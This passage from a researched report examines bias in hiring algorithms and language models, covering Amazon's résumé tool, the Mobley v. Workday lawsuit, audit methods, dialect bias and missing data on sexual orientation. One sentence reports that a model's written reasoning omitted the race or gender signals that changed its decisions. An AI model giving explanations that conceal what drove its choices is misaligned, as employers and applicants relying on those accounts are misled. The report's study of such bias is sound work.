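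Other traits have proxies too. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, points out that an address, a list of schools and a list of employers allow good guesses about race, age and gender. A graduation year is a close proxy for age, and a gap in employment may reflect an illness. Some of these features are also relevant to the job. Graduation year, for instance, is a rough guide to experience, so removing it can make the model less accurate, but keeping it lets the model treat older applicants differently.

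### Amazon's résumé model

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is the best-known example of a model that learned such proxies. Dastin (2018) reported on it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five people who knew the project and spoke anonymously. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The team taught the models to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Amazon had received these résumés over ten years, mostly from men. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

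By 2015, Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés that included the word "women's". It gave little weight to skills that were common among applicants, such as writing computer code. Instead it favoured verbs that men used more often on engineering résumés, including "executed" and "captured".

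Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the people Dastin interviewed said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. An engineer looking for gendered words would think of "women's" but probably not of verbs like "executed", and there were tens of thousands of other terms to check.

Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, and bias was only one reason. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were close to random, so removing the gender bias alone would not have made them useful.

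Dastin does not say what outcome the models learned to predict, so the cause of the bias is unclear. If the label was whom Amazon had hired, the models may have copied recruiters' past choices, and adding more women's résumés labeled the same way would not have helped. If the models scored candidates by their similarity to past applicants, the scarcity of women in the data could have been enough to cause the bias, and a balanced set of résumés might have reduced it. Dastin also does not report how many women were in the data or how large the penalty was.

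It is also unclear whether the tool kept any woman from being hired. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Goodman wrote that reproducing the make-up of the existing workforce is "virtually guaranteed" when software looks for résumés that resemble those in its training data. An experiment with another company's records suggests that the outcome depends more on the model's design than her claim implies.

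### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compares a Fortune 500 firm's recruiters with two models, using applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Both models predict the chance that an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The ordinary model picks the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring model adds a bonus that grows with its uncertainty about an applicant, so it favours people whose backgrounds are rare in its training data.

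In a simplified example, a firm has interviewed 900 people with a familiar background and hired 270 of them (30%). It has interviewed only 24 people with an unfamiliar background and hired 6 (25%). The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is 1.5 percentage points for the first group and 8.8 for the second. Adding a bonus of one standard error raises the groups' scores to 31.5% and 33.8%. The exploring model, which includes this bonus, therefore ranks applicants with the unfamiliar background higher, although the ordinary model ranks them lower.

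The firm then interviews 76 more people from the second group. If it hires 19 of them, the estimate stays at 25%, but the bonus shrinks to 4.3 points and the exploring model selects from the familiar group again. If it hires 34, the estimate rises to 40%, and the ordinary model will now select from the second group too. If the firm had used only the ordinary model, it might never have discovered this higher rate.

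The table gives the main results. The hiring rates are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the people the models picked.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Goodman's argument would explain why the ordinary model more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, but not why it raised the share who were women.

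Li and colleagues conclude that a firm need not give up quality to gain diversity. That is true relative to the recruiters, since the exploring model beat them on both measures. But it led to about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model. A firm may recover some of those hires later if what it learns from exploring improves its choices.

Li and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways. First, they looked only at interviewed applicants. The firm hired those with high model scores far more often than those with low scores, while recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship to who was hired. Second, they estimated outcomes for applicants who weren't interviewed from those of interviewees with similar résumés. Third, they compared the applicants picked by strict and lenient screeners, to whom the firm had assigned applicants at random. The strict screeners'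 picks did no better, which suggests that the screeners weren't spotting talent that the models missed.

Without access to applicants' race, ethnicity and gender, the exploring model still picked more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. The main change was that it picked more Asian and fewer white applicants. Exploration therefore does not require giving the model a protected trait or setting a quota.

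However, the study only replayed past applications, so neither model decided whom the firm interviewed, and each could learn only from those of its picks whom the recruiters had also interviewed. The label is the firm's own hiring decision, so it reflects any prejudice that interviewers have against Black candidates. Ratings and promotions for a small group of employees offer some reassurance, since the two models' scores seemed to track them better than the scores of a model that copied the recruiters. Still, the study covers one firm, and the results may not carry over to employers with different applicants.

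### Games, speech and video in place of résumés

Some vendors test applicants instead of reading their résumés. One, pymetrics, has applicants play up to 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics trains a model for each job. The positive examples are the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role, and the negative examples are random profiles from pymetrics's database.

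A hiring model trained to distinguish a client's employees from people outside the company does not learn how good employees differ from bad ones, so it cannot separate traits that the job requires from traits that the workforce happens to share. If the client supplies 50 employees as examples and most are in their twenties, quick reactions may raise an applicant's score even in a job where speed hardly matters. The client influences the model mainly by choosing which employees serve as examples.

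Software that scores spoken answers may first transcribe them with a speech recogniser, which has its own training data. If that data includes few people with a particular accent or speech impairment, the recogniser may make more mistakes with them, and the scoring model then scores inaccurate transcripts of their answers. Adding such people to the employer's training data would not correct the transcripts.

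Dastin reported that HireVue, a large vendor of video interviews, was analysing candidates' speech and facial expressions in 2018. By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used its algorithms, according to a figure cited by Bommasani and colleagues. The law firm Dickinson Wright (2025) reports legal action against HireVue and the software company Intuit over the ACLU's claim that their hiring technology disadvantages disabled and minority applicants. This allegation does not establish an error rate. A direct test would have people with different accents or speech impairments give the same answers, then compare their transcripts and scores.

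### The four-fifths rule and New York's audits

Outsiders who cannot see the training data can still compare how often a tool selects each group. Under US guidance, a group's impact ratio is a warning sign if it is below 0.8, which is known as the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues also require the difference to be statistically significant. Their test divides the difference between the selection rates s₁ and s₂ by its standard error:

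z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If a tool advances 30 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67 but z is only 1.6, so the tool passes. With 200 applicants in each group and the same rates, z is 2.3 and the tool fails. The test is therefore less likely to detect the same disparity when it affects a group with few applicants.

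Pooling results from different jobs can also hide a disparity. A vendor might screen applicants for a warehouse and a bank, each with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. If it recommends 60% of Black and 50% of white applicants to the warehouse, and 20% of Black and 30% of white applicants to the bank, it recommends 40% of each group overall. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is then 1 across both jobs, but 0.67 at the bank.

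Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of pattern in about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, its models recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. Pymetrics's own researchers had also found no problem in pooled data. But among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% failed. With so many positions tested, some will fail by chance, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 10.6%. The corrected figure was 5.3% for Asian applicants and below 1% for Hispanic and white applicants.

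The positions where the tool disadvantaged Black people attracted many applicants and received 26% of the applications from Black people. These positions were more common in computing and mathematical jobs (16.7% of positions) than in sales (3.1%). Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, and the results could differ for the rest.

These disparities arose even though the games contain no names, colleges or other obvious clues to race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before use. One possible reason is distribution shift, in which a model that passes a bias check on one group of people would fail it on those who apply for a particular job. The data cover applicants and the recommendations they received, but not the employees who served as training examples, so they show unequal selection but not whether a scarcity of Black employees in the training data caused it.

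New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audits need not cover age, disability or sexual orientation, so a tool could reject nearly everyone over 50 without the published audit showing it. The ratios also don't show who was in the training data.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found fault with the law's enforcement.

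### *Mobley v. Workday*

Age is central to the most prominent American lawsuit over hiring software. Workday sells a platform that employers use to receive and sort applications. The plaintiffs say more than 356 million applications went through the platform in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which cites Reuters. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after companies that used the platform rejected him more than 100 times.

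He claims that Workday's tools have a disparate impact by race, age and disability, meaning that they harm people on these grounds whether or not anyone intended it. Judge Rita Lin rejected a claim of intentional discrimination. To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and did not receive a recommendation from its AI. At this stage, Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that the members were in a similar position. The court allowed lawyers to notify possible members,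 but it did not decide whether the tools disadvantage older people.

Lin's rulings in 2026 also decided only what the plaintiffs could argue, not whether they were right. In March she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reported. On 22 June, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she allowed claims under California law and one plaintiff's claim that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

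On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

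Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from rejections alone, but it doesn't show that the tools are fair, since most applications fail anyway. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off. That requires applicants' ages or a substitute, and graduation years might work, since Lin thought in 2025 that they could help identify members of the collective.

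The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so repeats past biases. Workday disputes this and told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". Even if that is true, the tools could still be biased through proxies, as the example of the word "women's" shows.

An earlier version of the complaint alleged more specifically that the pymetrics algorithms available through Workday learn only from a company's current employees. Bommasani and colleagues confirm that pymetrics took its positive examples from current employees, but not that this harmed the people in the lawsuit. Workday told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI, and its November brief does not list it among the three features in dispute. Those three match résumés to job postings, measure how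 well applications fit, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built them and trained them on different data.

No court has found that older, Black or disabled people were scarce in the data behind these tools, or that the tools put them at a disadvantage. Even if the plaintiffs win, the case may not establish what the data contained, because they need to prove that a tool caused unequal outcomes but not how it did so.

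### State rules on hiring software

State law has become more important as federal agencies have withdrawn from such cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on disparate impact. Lin's June ruling lets applicants from other states use California's anti-discrimination law against Workday, because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

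HR Dive reported in March 2026 that a Colorado law, then due to take effect at the end of June, would require employers using high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. This gives employers there a reason to ask software vendors which people's records they used to train the software.

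## Language models that rank and describe people

Employers can also rank applicants with a language model that was never trained on hiring records. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT on a huge collection of text, mostly written for other purposes. A recruiter can ask one to compare two résumés without training it further. Any skew in its answers comes from that text, from developers' later changes to the model, or from how the recruiter words the request.

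### From web text to a recommendation

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next word in text taken largely from websites, and each error leads to a small adjustment to the model. If the next word is "he" in 850 of 1,000 passages about engineers and "she" in the other 150, the model learns to give "he" a probability of about 85%.

Developers then adjust the model further in post-training. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training on this human feedback makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters mark down answers that assume an engineer is a man, the model will make that assumption less often, even though the web text has not changed. Post-training can weaken or reverse a pattern learned from the web. It can also leave a pattern unchanged because no rater noticed it.

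A group's share of web text is harder to define than its share of a table of past applicants, because web text has no rows to count. Researchers could count authors, but they rarely know who wrote a page. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) cites studies suggesting that men are overrepresented among Reddit users and Wikipedia editors, but those studies date from 2013 and 2011. Researchers could count mentions instead, but names are ambiguous. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) looked up first names in a public collection of text. Among the names they listed for White women, the most frequent was May, which is also a month and a verb.

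Even an accurate count would not show how the text portrays people. Guilbeault and colleagues examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, the women were 6.5 years younger on average. GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, shows the same pattern. Across 3,495 social roles, the more strongly the model associated a role with men, the more strongly it associated it with older age (a correlation of 0.87). This material has no shortage of women, but it misrepresents their ages, so adding more of it would repeat the error.

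Raising a group's share can also create new distortions. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) gives the example of Google's Gemini image generator, which depicted Nazi soldiers as people of colour.

### Changing only the name

Since companies rarely publish their training text, researchers mostly test what the models produce. In a paired audit, they give a model two applications that are identical except for a signal of the applicant's group, usually a name. Economists developed the method by sending made-up applications to real employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one such experiment, with over 83,000 applications, employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names.

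Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job postings and asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview. In most pairs, both applicants got the same answer. In 953 pairs only the applicant with a White name got a "yes", and in 443 only the applicant with a Black name did. The gap between the two groups' "yes" rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, about the same as in the experiment with real employers.

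If the name made no difference, the pairs with different answers should split about evenly. McNemar's test checks this. With b pairs favouring one group and c favouring the other, it calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here that is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

A paired audit doesn't require data on how rejected applicants would have performed, which employers lack. It also avoids a weakness of the impact ratio, because the two applicants have the same qualifications. But when the two answers differ, the audit cannot show which one was right, and a name may signal education or income as well as race.

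A difference in ratings between two names also doesn't show how either name compares with no name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added nameless résumés to test this. One Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. An audit that compared only résumés with names might have found no problem.

First names signal race and gender well, which helps explain why most audits study those two traits. An audit of sexual orientation needs another signal, such as membership of an organisation.

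### Embedding models and the frequency of names

Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers, and software ranks résumés by how similar their lists are to the list for a job description. The test used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. For each job, they took the top 10% of résumés and checked whether each group appeared equally often. Each comparison between groups involved 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation.

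| Groups compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Men / women | 52% | 11% | 37% |
| White men / Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women / Black men | 67% | 15% | 19% |
| White women / Black women | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| White men / White women | 19% | 26% | 56% |
| White / Black, with equally frequent names | 22% | 52% | 26% |

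The percentages are shares of tests, so they don't show how large each gap was. Black men did worst, and analyzing race and gender separately would have hidden how much worse they did than Black women.

The last row suggests that much of the apparent preference for White names in the first row may be a preference for names that are more common in the training text. In the main tests, White names were about 5.5 times as frequent in web text as Black names, to match the two groups' shares of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were as rare as the Black names, the models favoured Black names more often than White ones. A preference for common names is close to representation bias in the strict sense, and it would still harm Black applicants if their names are rarer in the training text.

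The evidence is indirect, however. Mistral keeps its training data secret, so Wilson and Caliskan counted names in a different collection of text. The rarer White names, such as Wilbert and Bennie, may also suggest a different age or social class.

### Age in résumés that a model wrote

Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI chat model from 2024, write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience.

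The same model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men.

The model gave the older applicants different careers, so the study was not a paired audit. A higher score for a 60-year-old may reflect the extra experience on the résumé. The result therefore does not contradict the claim in *Mobley v. Workday* that hiring software disadvantages people over 40. Testing that claim would require changing an applicant's apparent age while keeping the relevant experience the same, which none of the résumé studies described here did.

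### Chat models that favour women and Black applicants

Several studies of newer chat models found that they favoured women, the opposite of Wilson and Caliskan's result. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions, and all 22 favoured women. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and used each label equally often for men and women, the difference disappeared.

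The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time. If the two effects are additive, the models choose a woman listed first about 70% of the time and a man listed first about 57% of the time. An audit that always listed the same gender first could therefore get the direction of the bias wrong.

The models favoured women in all 70 professions, though the result for carpenters could be due to chance. They favoured women more strongly in professions with more women, which suggests that they had learned from text who does which job. But a model that merely copied the workforce would choose men for male-dominated jobs, so something else must have shifted the choices towards women. Rozado leaves open whether it came from pretraining or post-training.

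*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that racial and gender gaps in interview rates can depend on details an audit leaves out. Karvonen and Marks told models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to discriminate. The gaps were close to zero with a simple prompt, but reached up to 12 percentage points when the prompt also included a company's name, location and description of its culture. These gaps always favoured Black and female applicants. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

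The added text came partly from Meta's careers page, which praises diversity, but the gap stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed that praise. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the applicant's apparent race or gender, its written reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer who reads a model's explanations would miss the bias.

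Leaving names off résumés may not remove racial bias either. Models also favoured applicants who listed an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed one at Georgetown or Emory. When Karvonen and Marks neutralised the models' internal signal for race, this gap shrank too, which is evidence that the college was acting as a proxy for race.

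### Models released up to spring 2026

Gao and colleagues made the broadest comparison across model generations, covering 14 models dated from May 2023 to April 2026. The table shows the callback gaps for five of them, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that White or male names got more callbacks.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
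| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White or male names. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest racial gap was 3.01 points in favour of Black names, in Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest gender gap was 5.80 points in favour of women, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

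These results are the best guide to recent models, but the test was simple. Each model saw a short profile and answered with one word, and Gao and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models. Karvonen and Marks found that near-zero gaps between groups in simple tests can grow when the prompt describes a real company, so GPT-5.4-mini could still favour one group when an employer uses its own instructions. The results also don't cover the more capable models released later in 2026.

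### Why the studies disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed a bias from web text and later brought it closer to zero. Other work on earlier models fits the first part of this explanation. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues had models write emails telling applicants whether they had the job, and in many settings the emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models, which also favoured White names, came from a pretrained model trained only to predict the next word.

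But the trend in Gao's panel depends on a single model from 2023. That model had already been trained with human feedback, so feedback alone does not reverse the bias, and what the raters reward must also matter.

A model's generation also cannot explain why the same model gives opposite results in different studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured women in Rozado's test but ranked men higher in *FAIRE* (2025), another test of résumé ranking. GPT-4o mini favoured women in both. The table compares four studies of GPT-4o mini.

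| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | Chose women more often |
| *FAIRE* | Rank applicants | Ranked women higher |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | $899 more for men |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Score résumés it had written | Older men highest, but young women above young men |

Keita and colleagues tested five older models on 2,484 résumés, and all five gave the male versions higher salary estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average. Besides having different names, the men and women were described differently. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man a "technical" professional and "technical lead". When the descriptions were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior HR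 expert.

The results for hiring and pay may differ because men earn more on average, and a model asked to estimate a salary may reproduce the pay gap in its training text. When asked whom to hire, a model may instead follow what it learned from feedback about discrimination. None of these studies tested this explanation.

The job advertisement can also affect how a model judges applicants. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT repeated that emphasis when it judged applicants. An employer therefore can't assume that a published audit of a model applies to its own use of that model.

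### Dialect, jobs and hypothetical trials

Post-training seems to have had much less effect on how models respond to dialect. African American English has its own grammar, such as "they be" for something habitual. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether dialect changes how models describe people when the text never mentions race. The researchers inserted 2,019 tweets in African American English, and a Standard American English version of each, into prompts such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy" in each dialect. The test covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

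The words that the models associated most with African American English were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. But when Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive words. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggest that these results were not just a response to non-standard writing in general.

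Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models on hypothetical criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard English.

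Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 gives a rough test of human feedback, because only GPT-3.5 was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models chose for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, the score went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. The two models may differ in other ways, but the contrast fits Hofmann and colleagues' explanation that developers filter out open racism and train against it, while common feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English equally. Web text also includes parodies of African American English, so adding more training text that looks like the dialect could add more mockery.

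Newer models show the same split between names and dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Compared with a White name, a Black name raised the share of people judged hireable by 3.1 percentage points, and an Arab name raised it by 7.6 points. Writing the same introduction in African American English lowered it by 30.5 points. Each effect had the same direction in all 19 models, although some models' changes were not significant. An audit that changed only names would suggest that these models favour Black applicants.

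The size of the dialect penalty is uncertain because Törnberg used only 15 pairs of introductions. He also compared the dialect only with Standard English, so part of the penalty may be for informal writing. Applicants who write their résumés in Standard English would avoid the penalty on those résumés, but software that scores spoken interviews or social media posts could still detect the dialect.

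The dialect penalty can be larger when models compare texts directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between dialects was larger when the models saw both versions of a tweet together, though this did not hold consistently for other Llama models. The gender gap Rozado found also appeared mainly in direct comparisons, which suggests that scoring applicants one at a time may reduce both biases.

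Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse. Labeling a piece of writing differs from asking about a group of people, so this result does not necessarily contradict Hofmann's finding that models are positive when asked about African Americans. Positive wording can also hide a stereotype. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models writing in the dialect repeated stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing in very positive terms.

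None of these experiments involved a real court. Hofmann and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers were working on systems to predict legal outcomes, but they did not study one in use. PATTERN and COMPAS calculate scores from fixed items and do not use a defendant's prose, so the dialect results don't apply to them directly. Those results would matter if a court used a language model to summarise a defendant's statement or recommend a sentence. How often courts do this, and whether it changes sentences, is unknown.

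### How much the training text explains

A paired audit can show that changing a name changed the model's answer, but not why. The same gap could arise because one name appeared less often in the training data, because it appeared in more negative contexts, or because feedback trained the model to favour the other name.

Wilson and Caliskan's test with equally frequent names gives some support to scarcity in the training data as an explanation for bias. But if scarcity alone determined which groups models favor, chat models should also rate people with rarer minority names lower, and Törnberg found that all 19 chat models tested judged people with Black and Arab names more hireable. The evidence for distorted portrayal is stronger for age and dialect, because researchers found similar patterns in online media or in older human stereotypes. These are still correlations, since nobody changed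 the training text and measured the effect on the model's hiring choices.

Post-training is the most plausible reason for the reversal on names, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. Researchers could test it directly by running the same audit on one model before and after post-training. Some companies publish both versions, so outside researchers could do this without access to the training text. To isolate the effect of the training text, they would have to train copies of a model on collections that differ only in how often a group appears or how it is described. Alloula and colleagues varied groups' shares of the training data in this way for X-rays and online comments, but the experiment would cost far more for a large language model.

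## Groups the data do not record: sexual orientation, gender identity and small combined groups

Most of the evidence so far concerns race, gender and age, which courts and employers often record and researchers can signal on a made-up résumé. Records rarely include sexual orientation or gender identity (a person's own sense of their gender, which may differ from the one on their documents). Tomasev, McKee and colleagues call these unobserved characteristics in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021). An employer that does not know which applicants are gay cannot set a target share for gay people in its training data or find out whether its model makes more mistakes about them.

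### Why the records are missing

Tomasev and colleagues give several reasons why data may not record sexual orientation and gender identity. People who design forms may not think to ask. Where the law or public opinion is hostile, an answer could cost someone a job or put them in danger, and some governments restrict the collection of such data for that reason. People may also describe themselves differently over time or with different people, so an honest answer can be out of date a few years later.

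Prisoners have further reasons not to disclose their sexual orientation or gender identity. *Views and Experiences of LGBTQ+ People in Prison Regarding Their Psychosocial Needs*, a review of qualitative studies, reports that they may fear discrimination, violence or estrangement from their families. A blank in a prison file therefore doesn't mean the person is straight.

Even estimates of the group's size depend on the question asked. *Hate crimes against LGBT people* reports that about 2% of people aged 16 or over in the US National Crime Victimization Survey identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual between 2017 and mid-2019. *LGBTQ People on Sex Offender Registries in the US* (Meyer, Bouton and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 5.6% of American adults identify as LGBTQ, which also includes transgender people. To match the population, a dataset of 10,000 cases would need about 200 from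 this group by the first figure and 560 by the second.

Asking only some people can also make the answers much less useful. In July 2019 the victimization survey stopped asking everyone the question and began asking only people who had reported a crime against them. Fifty gay respondents reporting a crime would mean a rate of 5% if the survey had reached 1,000 gay people and 2.5% if it had reached 2,000, but the survey no longer recorded how many it had reached. A court that recorded orientation only for people who reoffended would likewise be unable to calculate a reoffending rate for gay people.

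### Sexual minorities in prison

The best US figures come from surveys of prisoners. Meyer and colleagues, who work with the Williams Institute at the UCLA School of Law, report that sexual minorities make up 9.3% of men and 42% of women in prison, and 6.2% of men and 36% of women in jail. These figures include people who identify as lesbian, gay or bisexual and people who had a same-sex experience before incarceration, so they are higher than a count of identity alone. The wider definition is unlikely to fully explain a figure as high as 42%, though. In *A cross-sectional survey of reproductive, gynecological, and breast health histories and status*, a third of 68 people in a women's prison in British Columbia identified as bisexual.

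In women's prisons, sexual minorities are often a large enough group to study. If a prison system followed 1,000 released women and 420 of them belonged to sexual minorities, it could measure a risk tool's error rate for them to within about 4 percentage points, but only if it had recorded which women they were.

### The male-victim item in Static-99R

Static-99R, a widely used risk tool, has an item that is closely tied to sexual orientation. The tool estimates the risk that a man convicted of a sexual offence will commit another. Its ten items give a total between −3 and 12, and a man gets one point if any of his victims was male. Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016) justify the point on the ground that men with male victims reoffend at a higher rate, and treat such victims as a sign of "increased sexual deviance".

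The item is a partial proxy for the man's sexual orientation, because when a gay man commits a sexual offence, the victim is more likely to be male. However, a man with a male victim need not be gay. A second item adds a point if the man has never lived with a partner for two years. Type Investigations (2018), an investigative news organisation, points out that living with a same-sex partner used to be risky for many Americans and sometimes still is.

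The rules exclude some cases that would obviously penalise gay men. Consenting adults who have sex in public do not count as victims, and neither does a 15-year-old boy in a willing relationship with a 16-year-old boy, even if a court convicts the older boy. But if a man did not tell a partner that he had HIV, the partner counts as a victim, and the man gets the point if that partner is male.

Supporters of the item rely on its record as a predictor. Helmus and Thornton (2015), in *Stability and Predictive and Incremental Accuracy of the Individual Items of Static-99R*, combined 22 samples totaling 8,053 men. With few exceptions, each item predicted sexual reoffending and improved prediction beyond the other items. About half the items predicted much better in some samples than in others.

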